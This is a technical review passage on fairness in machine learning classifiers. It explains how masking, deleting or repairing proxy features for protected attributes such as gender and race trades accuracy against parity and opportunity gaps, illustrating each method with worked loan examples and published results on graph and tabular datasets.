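# Masking Features Correlated with a Protected Attribute and Clamping Encoder Weights: What Group Fairness Costs in Accuracy

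## Protected attributes, proxy features and how the trade-off is measured

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones, for instance loan applicants into those who will repay and those who won't. Its *utility* is how well it predicts. A *protected attribute* (many papers write "sensitive attribute") is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which decisions about people should not depend. *Group fairness* requires some rate, such as the share of applicants approved, to be equal across the groups that a protected attribute defines. It concerns only averages, so a classifier can satisfy it and still treat two similar people differently.

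Withholding the protected attribute from a classifier often fails to make its predictions fair, because other columns correlate with the attribute and carry much of the same information. These columns are called *proxy features*. Researchers have built methods that look for proxy features, weaken or remove them, and limit how strongly a model can use them. But proxy features are often useful predictors, so weakening them tends to make predictions worse. How much utility these methods lose, and how much fairness they gain, depends a good deal on how one measures both.

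### Why deleting the column is not enough

A lender's model can approve men more often than women even when the gender column is deleted before training, because the remaining columns can be correlated with gender. Training gives weight to any column that helps predict the *label*, the recorded outcome, which here is whether the client repaid. If the men have more years of unbroken employment on average, a model that relies on those years will favour men even without access to gender. If the label reflects past loan officers' preference for men, even a column with no bearing on repayment can become useful in training because it helps to tell men from women.

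Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations*, describe deleting the protected attribute, or "fairness through unawareness", as the simplest and most common approach among organisations. As a caution, they cite an Amazon hiring tool trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, which learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women". Several columns that each contain little information about gender can also identify it together, and Morse and colleagues list such sets as a separate source of unfairness.

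In *Fairway*, Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020) removed the protected column from the training and test data of five datasets: census records with incomes, criminal histories with reoffending, two collections of credit records, and a set of heart patients. They used logistic regression, which scores each case by a weighted sum of its columns. They report "almost no change" in their bias measures but give no figures for this test.

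After checking the correlations between columns, *Fairway* concludes that the bias remaining when the protected attribute is deleted comes from labels that record unfair decisions by people or earlier algorithms, not from proxies. The two explanations are partly compatible. Training on biased labels rewards a model for favouring one group, but the model can approve that group more often only through columns that carry information about it. If the remaining columns, taken together, carried no such information, approval rates would be equal whatever the labels were. However, the *Fairway* measures compare error rates among people with the same label, and those rates could still differ between groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that deleting the attribute doesn't remove the bias, but it only weakly supports any explanation of the cause.

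*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes a smaller test that bears more directly on proxies. It used the records of 1,000 German bank clients, blanking out one column at a time and training a simple model after each change. The gap between men and women remained when only the gender column was blank. Blanking other columns almost always narrowed the gap, and tended to narrow it more when the column correlated more strongly with gender.

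### The measures, on ten loan applicants

An invented example with ten loan applicants illustrates the measures. The lender has deleted gender from its data and approves applicants based only on whether they have at least five years of unbroken employment.

| Applicant | Gender | Years employed | Repaid | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | man | 10 | yes | yes |
| B | man | 8 | yes | yes |
| C | man | 7 | yes | yes |
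| D | man | 6 | no | yes |
| E | man | 3 | no | no |
| F | woman | 9 | yes | yes |
| G | woman | 5 | yes | yes |
| H | woman | 4 | yes | no |
| I | woman | 2 | no | no |
| J | woman | 1 | no | no |

A positive label here is a repaid loan and a positive prediction is an approval. The *base rate* is the share of a group whose true label is positive. It is 60% for the men and 60% for the women. (Had the base rates differed, equal approval rates would have forced some mistakes on any model.)

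Write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the shares of the two groups that receive a positive prediction, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ for the same shares among people whose true label is positive. The two fairness measures that recur in this literature are

$$\Delta_{SP} = |p_0 - p_1|$$

$$\Delta_{EO} = |q_0 - q_1|$$

The first is the *parity gap*, the difference in approval rates between the groups. The lender approves four of five men (80%) and two of five women (40%), a gap of 40 percentage points. The second is the *opportunity gap*, which here is the same difference among only the people who repaid. All three men who repaid got loans, but only two of the three women did, a gap of 33 points. A perfect predictor has an opportunity gap of zero, but its parity gap equals the difference in base rates. This is one reason why people who think the labels are sound prefer the opportunity gap, while people who distrust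 the labels do not.

Utility has several measures too, and they can move in different directions:

- *Accuracy* is the share of correct predictions. The rule errs on D, who got a loan and defaulted, and on H, who would have repaid. Accuracy is 80%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative cases that the model predicts to be positive. Four applicants did not repay and the lender approved one of them, which makes 25%.
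- *F1* combines two shares: the share of approvals that turned out well (five of six) and the share of good payers who got approval (also five of six). Its formula is twice the true positives, divided by twice the true positives plus all the errors, so 10/12, or 83%. Correct rejections do not enter into it, which matters when most labels are positive.
- *AUC* is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Six payers and four non-payers make 24 pairs, and years of employment put 22 of them in the right order. The two failures pair D with G and with H. AUC is 92%, and since it depends only on the ranking, it would be the same at any cutoff.

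That leaves the link between the column and gender. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation,

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x - \mu_x)(s - \mu_s)]}{\sigma_x \sigma_s}$$

where $x$ is the feature, $s$ is the group, $\mu$ stands for a mean and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The men in the table average 6.8 years and the women 4.2, and with gender coded as 1 for men and 0 for women the correlation comes to 0.45.

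Morse and colleagues recommend a different coefficient, Kendall's tau, which uses only the rank order of the values, and advise caution with any feature that scores above about 0.5. The version of tau that allows for ties is 0.39 for this column, so the column would pass a screen at 0.5, even though a rule that uses only this column approves men at twice the rate of women. A moderately correlated feature can produce a very large gap if the model relies on it heavily enough.

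### Encoders, weights and graphs

A model's weights determine how strongly each feature affects its output. A neural network computes layers of weighted sums, and a *weight* is the number by which it multiplies a feature before adding the result to the others. If the weight on years of employment is 0.6, each extra year raises the sum by 0.6, whereas a weight of −0.6 would lower it by the same amount. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the known labels. The *encoder* is the part of the network that turns a person's features into an internal representation, a short list of numbers. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) uses 16 numbers per person. A small final layer then converts the representation into a score.

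A *graph neural network* (GNN) is a network for data in which the cases have links to one another, as in a social network. Each case is a *node*, and each link is an *edge*. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, write one layer of such a network in two steps:

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)})$$

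The layer first combines the current representations $h_u$ of all neighbours $u \in \mathcal{N}(v)$ of node $v$, for example by averaging them, and then merges the result with the node's own representation. This mixing is called *propagation*. After two layers, a node's representation also depends on the neighbours of its neighbours, and each further layer extends this reach by one more step.

Propagation can turn a moderate proxy into a perfect one. If each of the ten applicants in the earlier example is linked to everyone of the same gender and to nobody else, one round of averaging, with each applicant's own value included, gives every man 6.8 and every woman 4.2. The five-year rule then approves all the men and none of the women, which raises the parity gap from 40 points to 100. Real graphs are less extreme, but some come close. In the two social-network samples that Dai and Wang built,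 about 95% of the edges join people from the same region, which is the protected attribute there. On the first sample, a network that ignores the edges had an accuracy of 65.3% and a parity gap of 3.8 points, while a standard GNN had an accuracy of 70.2% and a parity gap of 9.9 points.

There are two natural places to intervene. One is the input. A *mask* is a vector $m$ with one entry per feature, and the network receives each feature multiplied by its entry: 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it alone, and a number in between weakens it. The other place is the model. *Weight clamping* sets a limit and cuts any weight beyond it back to the limit, with its sign kept. Under a limit of 0.2, a weight of 0.6 becomes 0.2, a weight of −0.6 becomes −0.2, and a weight of 0.1 stays as it is. In either case the contribution of feature $j$ to a sum is

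$$w_j \, m_j \, x_j$$

and the formula shows why someone might want both. If a mask only halves a feature, further training can double the weight and undo it. A limit on the weight closes that route.

### The graph datasets

Much of the evidence on masking and clamping comes from five graphs. Agarwal and colleagues built three of them from tabular data, and Dai and Wang sampled the other two from 2012 data on Pokec, a Slovak social network.

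| Graph | People | Features | Protected attribute | Label to predict | What an edge means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 27 | gender | good or bad credit risk | similar credit accounts |
| Bail (also "Recidivism") | 18,876 | 18 | race (Black or White) | bail or no bail | similar criminal records and demographics |
| Credit | 30,000 | 13 | age (up to 25, or over) | default or no default on a card payment | similar spending and payments |
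| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 59 | region | field of work | friendship |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 59 | region | field of work | friendship |

Bail, Credit and the two Pokec graphs are still in use. *Grad2Fair* (2026) describes them as widely used, and *FairProp* (2026) tests on all four.

However, papers that name the same graph have not always run the same experiment. *FairProp* uses gender rather than region as the protected attribute on Pokec. Earlier studies reduced the many values of the field of work to two, which *FairMILE* (2022) calls a key limitation. Dai and Wang list 59 features per user, while *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 266 for Pokec-n and 277 for Pokec-z.

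Ye and colleagues also give the shares of positive labels: 51% on Pokec-n, 54% on Pokec-z and 78% on Credit. The positive label on Credit probably marks people who paid, since a default rate of 78% among card holders would be very surprising, but the paper describes a positive prediction as a prediction of default. The label's meaning affects how to interpret the opportunity gap, which is calculated only from people with positive labels. The gap compares how often the model correctly identifies young and old people who paid, or young and old defaulters if the paper's description is right.

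A more serious doubt about German, Bail and Credit is that their edges may add nothing, because they come from similarity between features the model already has. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares a standard GNN with a plain network that ignores the edges. On Bail, the plain network had an accuracy of 88.1%, against 84.5% for the GNN, and a parity gap of 0.8 points, against 7.4. The opportunity gap was about the same. On Credit, the plain network was more accurate and had smaller gaps on both measures. On German, the two were about equally accurate, but the parity gap was 7 points for the plain network and 37 for the GNN. Ignoring the edges is therefore a strong alternative to any fairness method on these three graphs, but many papers leave it out of their comparisons. On Pokec, the GNN is more accurate than the plain network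 but less fair, so there is a real trade-off.

### Reading a trade-off

The simplest summary of a trade-off is a ratio: how many points the gap shrank for each point of utility lost.

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{gap before} - \text{gap after}}{\text{utility before} - \text{utility after}}$$

The ten applicants show what it can and can't do. The lender keeps the same column and moves only the cutoff.

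| Years required | Men approved | Women approved | Parity gap | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 | 90% | 25% |
| 5 (the original rule) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 | 80% | 25% |
| 8 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20 | 70% | 0% |
| 9 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 60% | 0% |

Going from five years to eight reduces the parity gap by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 10 points, a ratio of 2. Going from five to nine or from five to one gives the same ratio. At one year, the lender is a *constant classifier*, which gives everyone the same prediction and so has no parity gap. The false positive rate distinguishes lending to everybody from lending to two people, which a bank would hardly regard as equivalent, but the ratio does not.

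Going from five years to four halves the gap and raises accuracy, so the ratio is −2, and a negative number of points "per point lost" has no sensible meaning. AUC is the same in every row of the table because the ranking never changes, so computing the ratio with AUC would require dividing by zero.

These problems also occur outside toy data. Agarwal and colleagues tested NIFTY, a method that trains a GNN so that flipping a person's protected attribute barely changes the representation. On Bail, with a common type of GNN called GCN, AUC fell from 86.5% to 81.4% and the parity gap fell from 8.5 points to 3.2, a ratio of about 1.0. Measuring utility by F1 lowers the ratio to 0.65, because F1 fell further than AUC. With GraphSAGE, another type of GNN, AUC on the same data rose from 91.3% to 92.4% and the parity gap widened from 1.8 points to 6.4. Because both differences change sign, the ratio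 is still positive. At 4.0, it looks better than the GCN result even though NIFTY made the parity gap worse.

Utility and fairness sometimes improve together. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, trained a GNN so that each combination of group and label contributed equally. On Bail, the parity gap fell from 3.8 points to 0.8, while AUC rose from 92.1% to 96.2% and accuracy from 88.6% to 92.6%, so there is no loss of utility to divide the fairness gain by. They attribute this to balancing, which they say both helps the worst-served group and makes the model generalise better. That seems plausible, but only 100 people in this graph have labels available for training. An unmodified model trained on so few labels is probably well short of its best, and almost any sound improvement to its training could raise both utility and fairness. The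 result is therefore weak evidence of how much utility a well-trained model would lose by being made fairer.

Plotting utility against the gap as a curve avoids most of these problems. Many methods have a setting that makes the fairness requirement stricter or looser, and each value of that setting gives a point on the curve. At the same utility, the method with the smaller gap is better, and a method with a larger gap at every level of utility is the worse choice throughout. Li and colleagues plot F1 against the parity gap and shade the region where a method beats the unmodified model on both.

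Most papers instead report a single pair of numbers per method, which depends on when training was stopped, a choice readers rarely notice. Qian and colleagues ran NIFTY on German and picked the final model in three ways, each taken from existing code. The first rule discards every training stage below a preset accuracy and AUC and keeps the fairest of the rest, which gave an accuracy of 69.2% and a parity gap of 2.6 points. Keeping the stage with the lowest error on held-out data gave the same accuracy and a gap of 8.2. Keeping the stage with the highest AUC on held-out data gave 61.6% and 5.6. The choice of rule therefore changed the parity gap by up to a factor of three and accuracy by nearly eight points. The original NIFTY comparison used the second rule for NIFTY and the third for its rival. Qian and colleagues propose a common rule that considers only stages within 5 to 10% of the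 best accuracy, AUC and F1 and picks the one with the smallest sum of the two gaps.

The baseline parity gap also varies between papers. For the same type of unmodified GNN on the German graph, Agarwal and colleagues report a gap of 42 points, Qian and colleagues report 37, and Li and colleagues report 35 ± 15 over ten runs. A difference of three or four points between two methods on that graph may well be noise.

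## Deleting columns that predict the protected attribute

Deleting the protected attribute can leave its proxies in the data, so the obvious next step is to delete those too. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses the term "suppression" for removing the attribute together with the columns that correlate highly with it. Suppression requires no change to the learning algorithm, and anyone can check which columns were removed. Deciding which columns to delete and when to stop is harder.

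### Prejudice Free Representations

Madhavan and Wadhwa (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Learning with Prejudice Free Representations*, automate the choice with an algorithm called Prejudice Free Representations (PFR). It works as follows:

1. Rescale every column to run from 0 to 1, so that their weights are comparable.
2. Train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other columns, and measure its AUC.
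3. If the AUC is above a threshold τ, delete the column that matters most to this classifier and return to step 2. With logistic regression, that is the column with the largest weight, ignoring its sign.
4. Once the AUC is no higher than τ, train the real model on the columns that remain.

If there are several protected attributes, the algorithm repeats the loop for each of them. A lower τ means more deletions.

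Madhavan and Wadhwa tested PFR on two datasets that are very common in this literature. *Adult* is an extract from the 1994 US census with 32,561 people and 14 columns, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women do. The other dataset, from the news organisation ProPublica, covers 6,167 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the county had screened with a commercial risk tool called COMPAS. The task is to predict whether police arrested them again within two years. Both datasets are old, so results on them are evidence about the methods rather than about any lender or court today.

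For τ, Madhavan and Wadhwa recommend the share of people who belong to the larger group:

$$\tau = \frac{\max(n_0, n_1)}{n_0 + n_1}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two groups. This is an odd choice, because it is the accuracy of a classifier that always guesses the larger group, whereas the AUC of a blind guess is 0.5 whatever the group sizes. Adult is 68% male, so the formula would give 0.68 and let a good deal of information about sex through. Madhavan and Wadhwa oversample the smaller group, however, and if that makes the groups equal in size, the formula gives 0.5.

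An AUC of 0.5 for logistic regression implies roughly that each remaining column has the same average in both groups. The columns can still carry information about sex, because two groups with the same average score can have different shares above a cutoff. So the "verifiable guarantee" of a prejudice-free model that Madhavan and Wadhwa describe seems too strong. It is even less justified if someone trains a more flexible model on the remaining columns, which they suggest as a use of PFR, because such a model can find combinations that logistic regression misses.

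Madhavan and Wadhwa split each categorical column into one yes-or-no column per value before running PFR, so the algorithm deletes single values rather than whole categorical columns. With race as the protected attribute and τ at 0.70, it deleted two marital statuses and 34 native countries from Adult, including the United States, Mexico, India and Germany. With sex, it deleted age, weekly working hours, five marital statuses, three kinds of employment and nine countries. Madhavan and Wadhwa point out that few people would have suspected working hours of predicting sex.

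Some of the columns deleted for predicting sex look strange, such as Scotland and Hungary. They probably had large weights because a weight measures how much a value shifts the prediction for a person who has it, regardless of how many people do. A country with a handful of immigrants, most of them men, can therefore have a large weight, even though deleting it barely lowers the AUC.

Surprisingly, the list also omits "relationship", a column that Adult normally has and whose values include husband and wife. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) screens columns for any single value that is much more common in one group, and finds that "husband" is a proxy for men and "wife" for women. PFR could hardly have reached 0.70 with that column present, so the version of Adult that Madhavan and Wadhwa used probably lacked it.

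Madhavan and Wadhwa measure fairness by *disparate impact*, the positive-prediction rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. For the ten loan applicants, it is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5. A value of 1 means no parity gap, and US regulators treat values below 0.8 as a warning sign. As τ fell, disparate impact moved towards 1 on both datasets, and accuracy fell. With race and sex protected together, the results on Adult lay between those for each alone. Madhavan and Wadhwa plot these results without tabulating them, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost with each step towards parity. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone in Adult is about 75% accurate, so a model with an accuracy in the high seventies has learned very little.

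They also compared PFR with earlier fairness methods, using race as the protected attribute. On one dataset, PFR came closer to parity than every earlier method except one that repairs features instead of deleting them, and accuracy was comparable. On the other dataset, the earlier methods were slightly more accurate, though a low τ brought PFR closer to parity.

Madhavan and Wadhwa argue that near-parity "should be achieved at any cost" and that developers should recover accuracy by collecting new columns unrelated to the protected attribute. This can work only up to a point, because the base rates of men and women in the Adult dataset differ by 20 percentage points, so no new column can make a model both perfectly accurate and equal in its approval rates.

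### Where deletion has something to remove

How much deletion can achieve depends on how strong the proxies are. Ceccon and colleagues measured proxy strength as PFR does, by the AUC of a logistic regression that predicts the protected attribute from the other columns. The AUC was 0.93 for sex on Adult but only 0.69 for race on the ProPublica data. With τ at 0.70, PFR would delete no columns from their version of the ProPublica data.

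Ceccon and colleagues then deliberately made the training labels unfair by changing a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, and tested the models on unaltered labels. Changing 20% of women's positive labels on Adult raised the opportunity gap from 8 points to 21, and changing all of them raised it to 55. On the ProPublica data, even changing all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels made no significant difference. When they deleted, one at a time, the columns most correlated with the attribute, unfair labels had less effect on the gap. The improvement was larger on Adult than on a newer census dataset with weak proxies. This is good evidence that deletion helps most when the labels are biased and the proxies are strong. A developer can measure how strong the proxies are, but usually has no unaltered labels to check whether the training labels are biased.

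Sharma recently tested the effect of deleting one column from 2018 California census data, again when predicting incomes above $50,000. The column was education, a proxy for the census category "some other race", which makes up 11.7% of the sample but at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma. Deleting it lowered AUC from 89.6% to 88.7%. The drop is small for a column one would expect to matter a lot for income, probably because other columns, such as occupation, carry some of the same information.

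However, Sharma doesn't report the gap in positive predictions before and after deletion, so the test shows how much accuracy was lost but not whether the gap narrowed. Education also counts as a proxy only under a lenient setting, which requires a value to be about three times as common inside the group as outside it. Under the stricter setting in Sharma's simulations, which requires it to be 19 times as common, education would not count. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on an alternative to deletion, so the company has an interest in deletion appearing to hurt accuracy.

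### Deleting what people judge unfair

*Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to choose columns by asking people instead of measuring correlations. The researchers surveyed 200 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about nine columns in the ProPublica data. The workers said whether using each column was fair, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made one group more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk.

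Most respondents accepted the use of the current charge and the number of prior offences, fewer accepted the juvenile record, and the fewest accepted age, sex and race. Very conservative respondents found the columns fairer than very liberal ones did, particularly when a column increased disparities. The choice of columns therefore depends on who is asked, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not claim that online workers are the right people to ask.

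The fairness of a set of columns $F$ is the share of respondents who accept every column in it:

$$\text{fairness}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|}$$

Here $U$ is the set of all respondents and $U_f$ those who consider column $f$ fair. Adding a column can never raise the fairness of a set, and lowers it only slightly if the people who object to the new column already object to another one in the set. This property (*submodularity* of the unfairness measure) allows a quick search for good sets. The selection algorithm looks for the most accurate model whose unfairness, one minus the fairness above, stays under a chosen limit. Nine columns give only 512 possible sets, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a model on each and confirmed that the quick search came close to the best answer. They also applied the search to 30 columns of New York police stops, which form over a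 billion possible sets.

At a limit of zero, the algorithm selects no columns and the model gives everyone the same prediction. As the limit rises, the algorithm first adds the number of prior offences, which raises accuracy sharply, and then the details of the charge, which raise it a little. At a limit of 0.55, it replaces the columns about the charge with age, and accuracy rises sharply again. Accuracy hardly improves at higher limits. The most accurate models therefore need age, a column that most respondents reject. None of the 512 models is very accurate, with accuracies ranging from roughly 54% to 68%.

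On both datasets, the sets of columns that people judged fair also produced similar error rates for white and non-white people. Part of this is automatic, since a model with no columns makes no distinctions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues attribute the rest to the low correlation between race and the columns that people accepted, and they warn that it need not hold elsewhere. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a logistic regression that used only fair features, and gave the protected attribute a weight of zero, still had a parity gap because the data were biased.

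### When deletion widens the gap

Deleting a harmless column can make a model less fair. In *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) built a network with an attention layer, which gives each column a share of the influence on the prediction. After training, they set one column's share to zero and recorded how accuracy and the parity gap changed.

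In the first simulated dataset, the model receives the protected attribute and a column that predicts the label well. The protected attribute is unrelated to both that column and the label. Switching off the useful column made accuracy collapse and widened the parity gap, because the model then relied on the protected attribute. In a second dataset, where the useful column was a strong proxy for the protected attribute, switching it off reduced both accuracy and the gap. On the Adult dataset, capital gains and losses improved both accuracy and parity, while relationship and marital status made parity worse.

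The first simulation is weaker evidence against deletion than it looks, because Mehrabi and colleagues did not retrain the model. A model retrained without the useful column would learn no relation between the protected attribute and the label, so it would probably not use the attribute or any proxy for it. But the same result can occur after retraining if a proxy has some predictive value of its own.

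Suppose a lender has equal numbers of men and women as applicants, and half of each have savings. Long employment is a proxy for gender: 80% of the men have it and 20% of the women, regardless of savings. The chances of repayment are:

| | Long employment | Short employment |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 90% | 70% |
| No savings | 30% | 10% |

A model with both columns approves everyone with savings. It is 80% accurate and has no parity gap. If the lender deletes the savings column, perhaps because customers find the question intrusive, the chances of repayment become 60% with long employment and 40% without. The retrained model approves exactly the people with long employment, so accuracy falls to 60% and the parity gap rises to 60 points. PFR would not delete savings, because savings reveal nothing about gender, but a survey of what people find fair might lead the lender to delete them.

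Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested deletion on simulated versions of the Adult dataset. They inferred from the data which columns influence which, and generated new datasets from the resulting diagrams. The direction of some influences was unclear, since the data fit equally well whether gender influences occupation or the reverse. In the first version, deleting working hours and marital status widened the opportunity gap by 15 points, while deleting education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 13. In the second, every deletion they tried narrowed the gap.

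PFR deletes working hours and most marital statuses to hide sex. The two results are compatible, because PFR also deletes other columns and Madhavan and Wadhwa measured disparate impact. Monjezi and colleagues also seem to have kept gender as an input, which would let their models use it in place of the deleted columns. Still, the effect of a deletion changed sign between two datasets that were indistinguishable based on the original data, so a developer should measure the gap after each deletion rather than assume that it shrinks.

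### Reordering people within a group

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object to all methods that use the protected attribute in training but withhold it at the time of decision. They simulated 2,000 job candidates whom an employer had hired on work experience alone. On average, the women had 5 years of experience, the men had 11, and the women had longer hair. A standard method of this kind nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted long-haired men who would not have qualified before. As a result, the order of candidates within each group no longer followed their qualifications.

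A test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme had a similar result. Lipton and colleagues changed a quarter of the women's admissions in the data to rejections and applied the same method. Five of the 43 applicants it newly rejected were women whose other columns resembled those of men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) restates the objection, arguing that such a method can favour applicants in human-computer interaction over those in machine learning because more women have historically chosen the former.

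Lipton and colleagues instead recommend a separate approval threshold for each group, which they prove gives the highest accuracy for any given pair of approval rates. Approving a person adds to expected accuracy in proportion to $p - 0.5$, where $p$ is the probability that the person's label is positive. A lender that must approve a fixed share of each group therefore does best by approving the people with the highest $p$ in each. A method without access to group membership will usually approve someone with a lower $p$ in place of someone with a higher one. On the Adult dataset, with accuracy at 85%, separate thresholds raised disparate impact from 0.31 to 0.53, whereas the method without access to sex gave 0.29.

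The proof also covers deletion, but the hair-length example fits it less closely. PFR removes proxies, so it wouldn't reward long hair. But experience and hair length both reveal gender in that example, so a τ near 0.5 would delete both and leave the employer with no way to rank anyone. The advantage of thresholds can also be small in practice. When Mehrabi and colleagues switched off every column that widened the parity gap on Adult, accuracy was 77% and the gap was 1.2 points. Group-specific thresholds did no better, with 77% accuracy and a gap of 1.3 points.

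The main reply to Lipton and colleagues is that separate thresholds require the protected attribute when the decision is made. Lenders rarely have it, as Sharma notes, and often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Even when they have it, holding men and women to different standards may be unlawful, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that its legal status is disputed. For a lender that lacks the attribute or cannot legally use it, separate thresholds are only a benchmark for how much accuracy a method gives up without access to the attribute.

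## Reducing the influence of proxy features without deleting them

An applicant's years of employment carry some information about both their gender and their chance of repayment, and deleting the column loses both. Other methods try to remove only the information about the protected attribute, either by changing the values in the column or by penalising the model for relying on them too heavily.

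### Giving every group the same distribution

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, replace each value in a numeric column with one that depends only on a person's rank within their own group. For someone in group $x$ with value $y$, the repaired value is

$$\bar{y} = F_A^{-1}(F_x(y)), \qquad F_A^{-1}(u) = \operatorname{median}_x F_x^{-1}(u)$$

Here $F_x(y)$ is the person's rank, as a share of the group, and $F_x^{-1}(u)$ is the value at rank $u$ in group $x$. The method looks up the value at the same rank in every group and gives everyone at that rank the median of those values. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 have the same rank in their groups, each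 two standard deviations above the average, so both receive 625.

After the repair, the column has the same distribution in every group, so it can't be used by itself to predict group membership. The order of people within each group stays the same. The table below shows the results for the ten loan applicants from earlier. Its last column shows the results of a simpler method, linear decorrelation, which is explained in the next part.

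| Applicant | Gender | Repaid | Years employed | After full repair | After decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | man | yes | 10 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| B | man | yes | 8 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| C | man | yes | 7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| D | man | no | 6 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| E | man | no | 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| F | woman | yes | 9 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| G | woman | yes | 5 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| H | woman | yes | 4 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| I | woman | no | 2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
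| J | woman | no | 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

If the lender still requires five years, it now approves three men and three women, all of whom repaid. The parity gap falls from 40 points to 0, and accuracy rises from 80% to 100%. The example favors this approach because men and women repay at the same rate and the longest-employed people in each group are the ones who repay.

Requiring five repaired years amounts to requiring seven actual years from men and four from women. With a single column, full repair is therefore equivalent to the group-specific thresholds that Lipton and colleagues recommend, and it has the same drawback, which is that the lender must know each new applicant's gender to find their rank. Feldman and colleagues also point to a legal difficulty. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court held that an employer had itself discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion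 test because of their racial impact.

Lenders can also repair the data partially. A setting $r$ between 0 and 1 moves each group's values only part of the way:

$$\bar{F}_x^{-1}(u) = (1 - r)\,F_x^{-1}(u) + r\,F_A^{-1}(u)$$

In the example, nothing changes until $r$ passes 0.5, when D drops below five years and the gap falls to 20 points. H reaches five years at $r = 0.67$, which closes the gap. With thousands of applicants, the change would be smoother.

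Feldman and colleagues tested the method on real data, varying the amount of repair in steps of 0.1. They measured utility as one minus the average of two error rates, one for people with positive labels and one for people with negative labels. On Adult, with gender protected, full repair lowered utility from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, with age protected, it lowered utility from about 72% to 50%, which is what a constant classifier scores. Repairing Adult for both race and gender lowered utility about as much as repairing it for whichever attribute caused the larger drop alone.

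The small accuracy loss measured on Adult is probably an underestimate. The repair needs ordered values, so Feldman and colleagues first deleted all unordered categorical columns, which on Adult include relationship and marital status. These were the strongest proxies for sex, and the comparison doesn't count any accuracy lost by deleting them.

The 22-point fall on the German data is harder to explain, since everyone keeps their rank within their age group. Feldman and colleagues suspect the dataset's labels are the cause, and note that earlier fairness methods also lost utility there. Noise alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall, even with only about 330 people in the test set.

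They also report that, at any level of fairness, some partially repaired version of the data gives higher accuracy than earlier methods. Some of that advantage came from their logistic regression, which gave equal weight to positive and negative labels. Even on unrepaired data, it was fairer and more accurate than the logistic regression in the earlier work.

The method is also limited because it repairs each column separately. Suppose that half of each gender has a high income and half has long employment. If the men with high incomes all have long employment and the women with high incomes all have short employment, the two columns together identify everyone's gender, though neither does so alone. The repair would leave both columns unchanged.

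### Removing the linear correlation

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for measuring and reducing unfairness, offers a simpler transformation called CorrelationRemover. It predicts each column from the protected attribute by linear regression and keeps only the residual, the part that the regression leaves unexplained. For one column $z$ and one attribute $s$,

$$z^* = z - (s - \bar{s})\,w, \qquad w = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z, s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}$$

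where $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s$. With men coded as 1 and women as 0, $w$ is simply the difference between the two groups' averages. For years of employment that is 6.8 − 4.2 = 2.6, and $\bar{s}$ is 0.5. Each man therefore loses 1.3 years and each woman gains 1.3. Both groups now average 5.5 years, so the correlation with gender is zero, and the five-year rule approves the same six people as it does after full repair.

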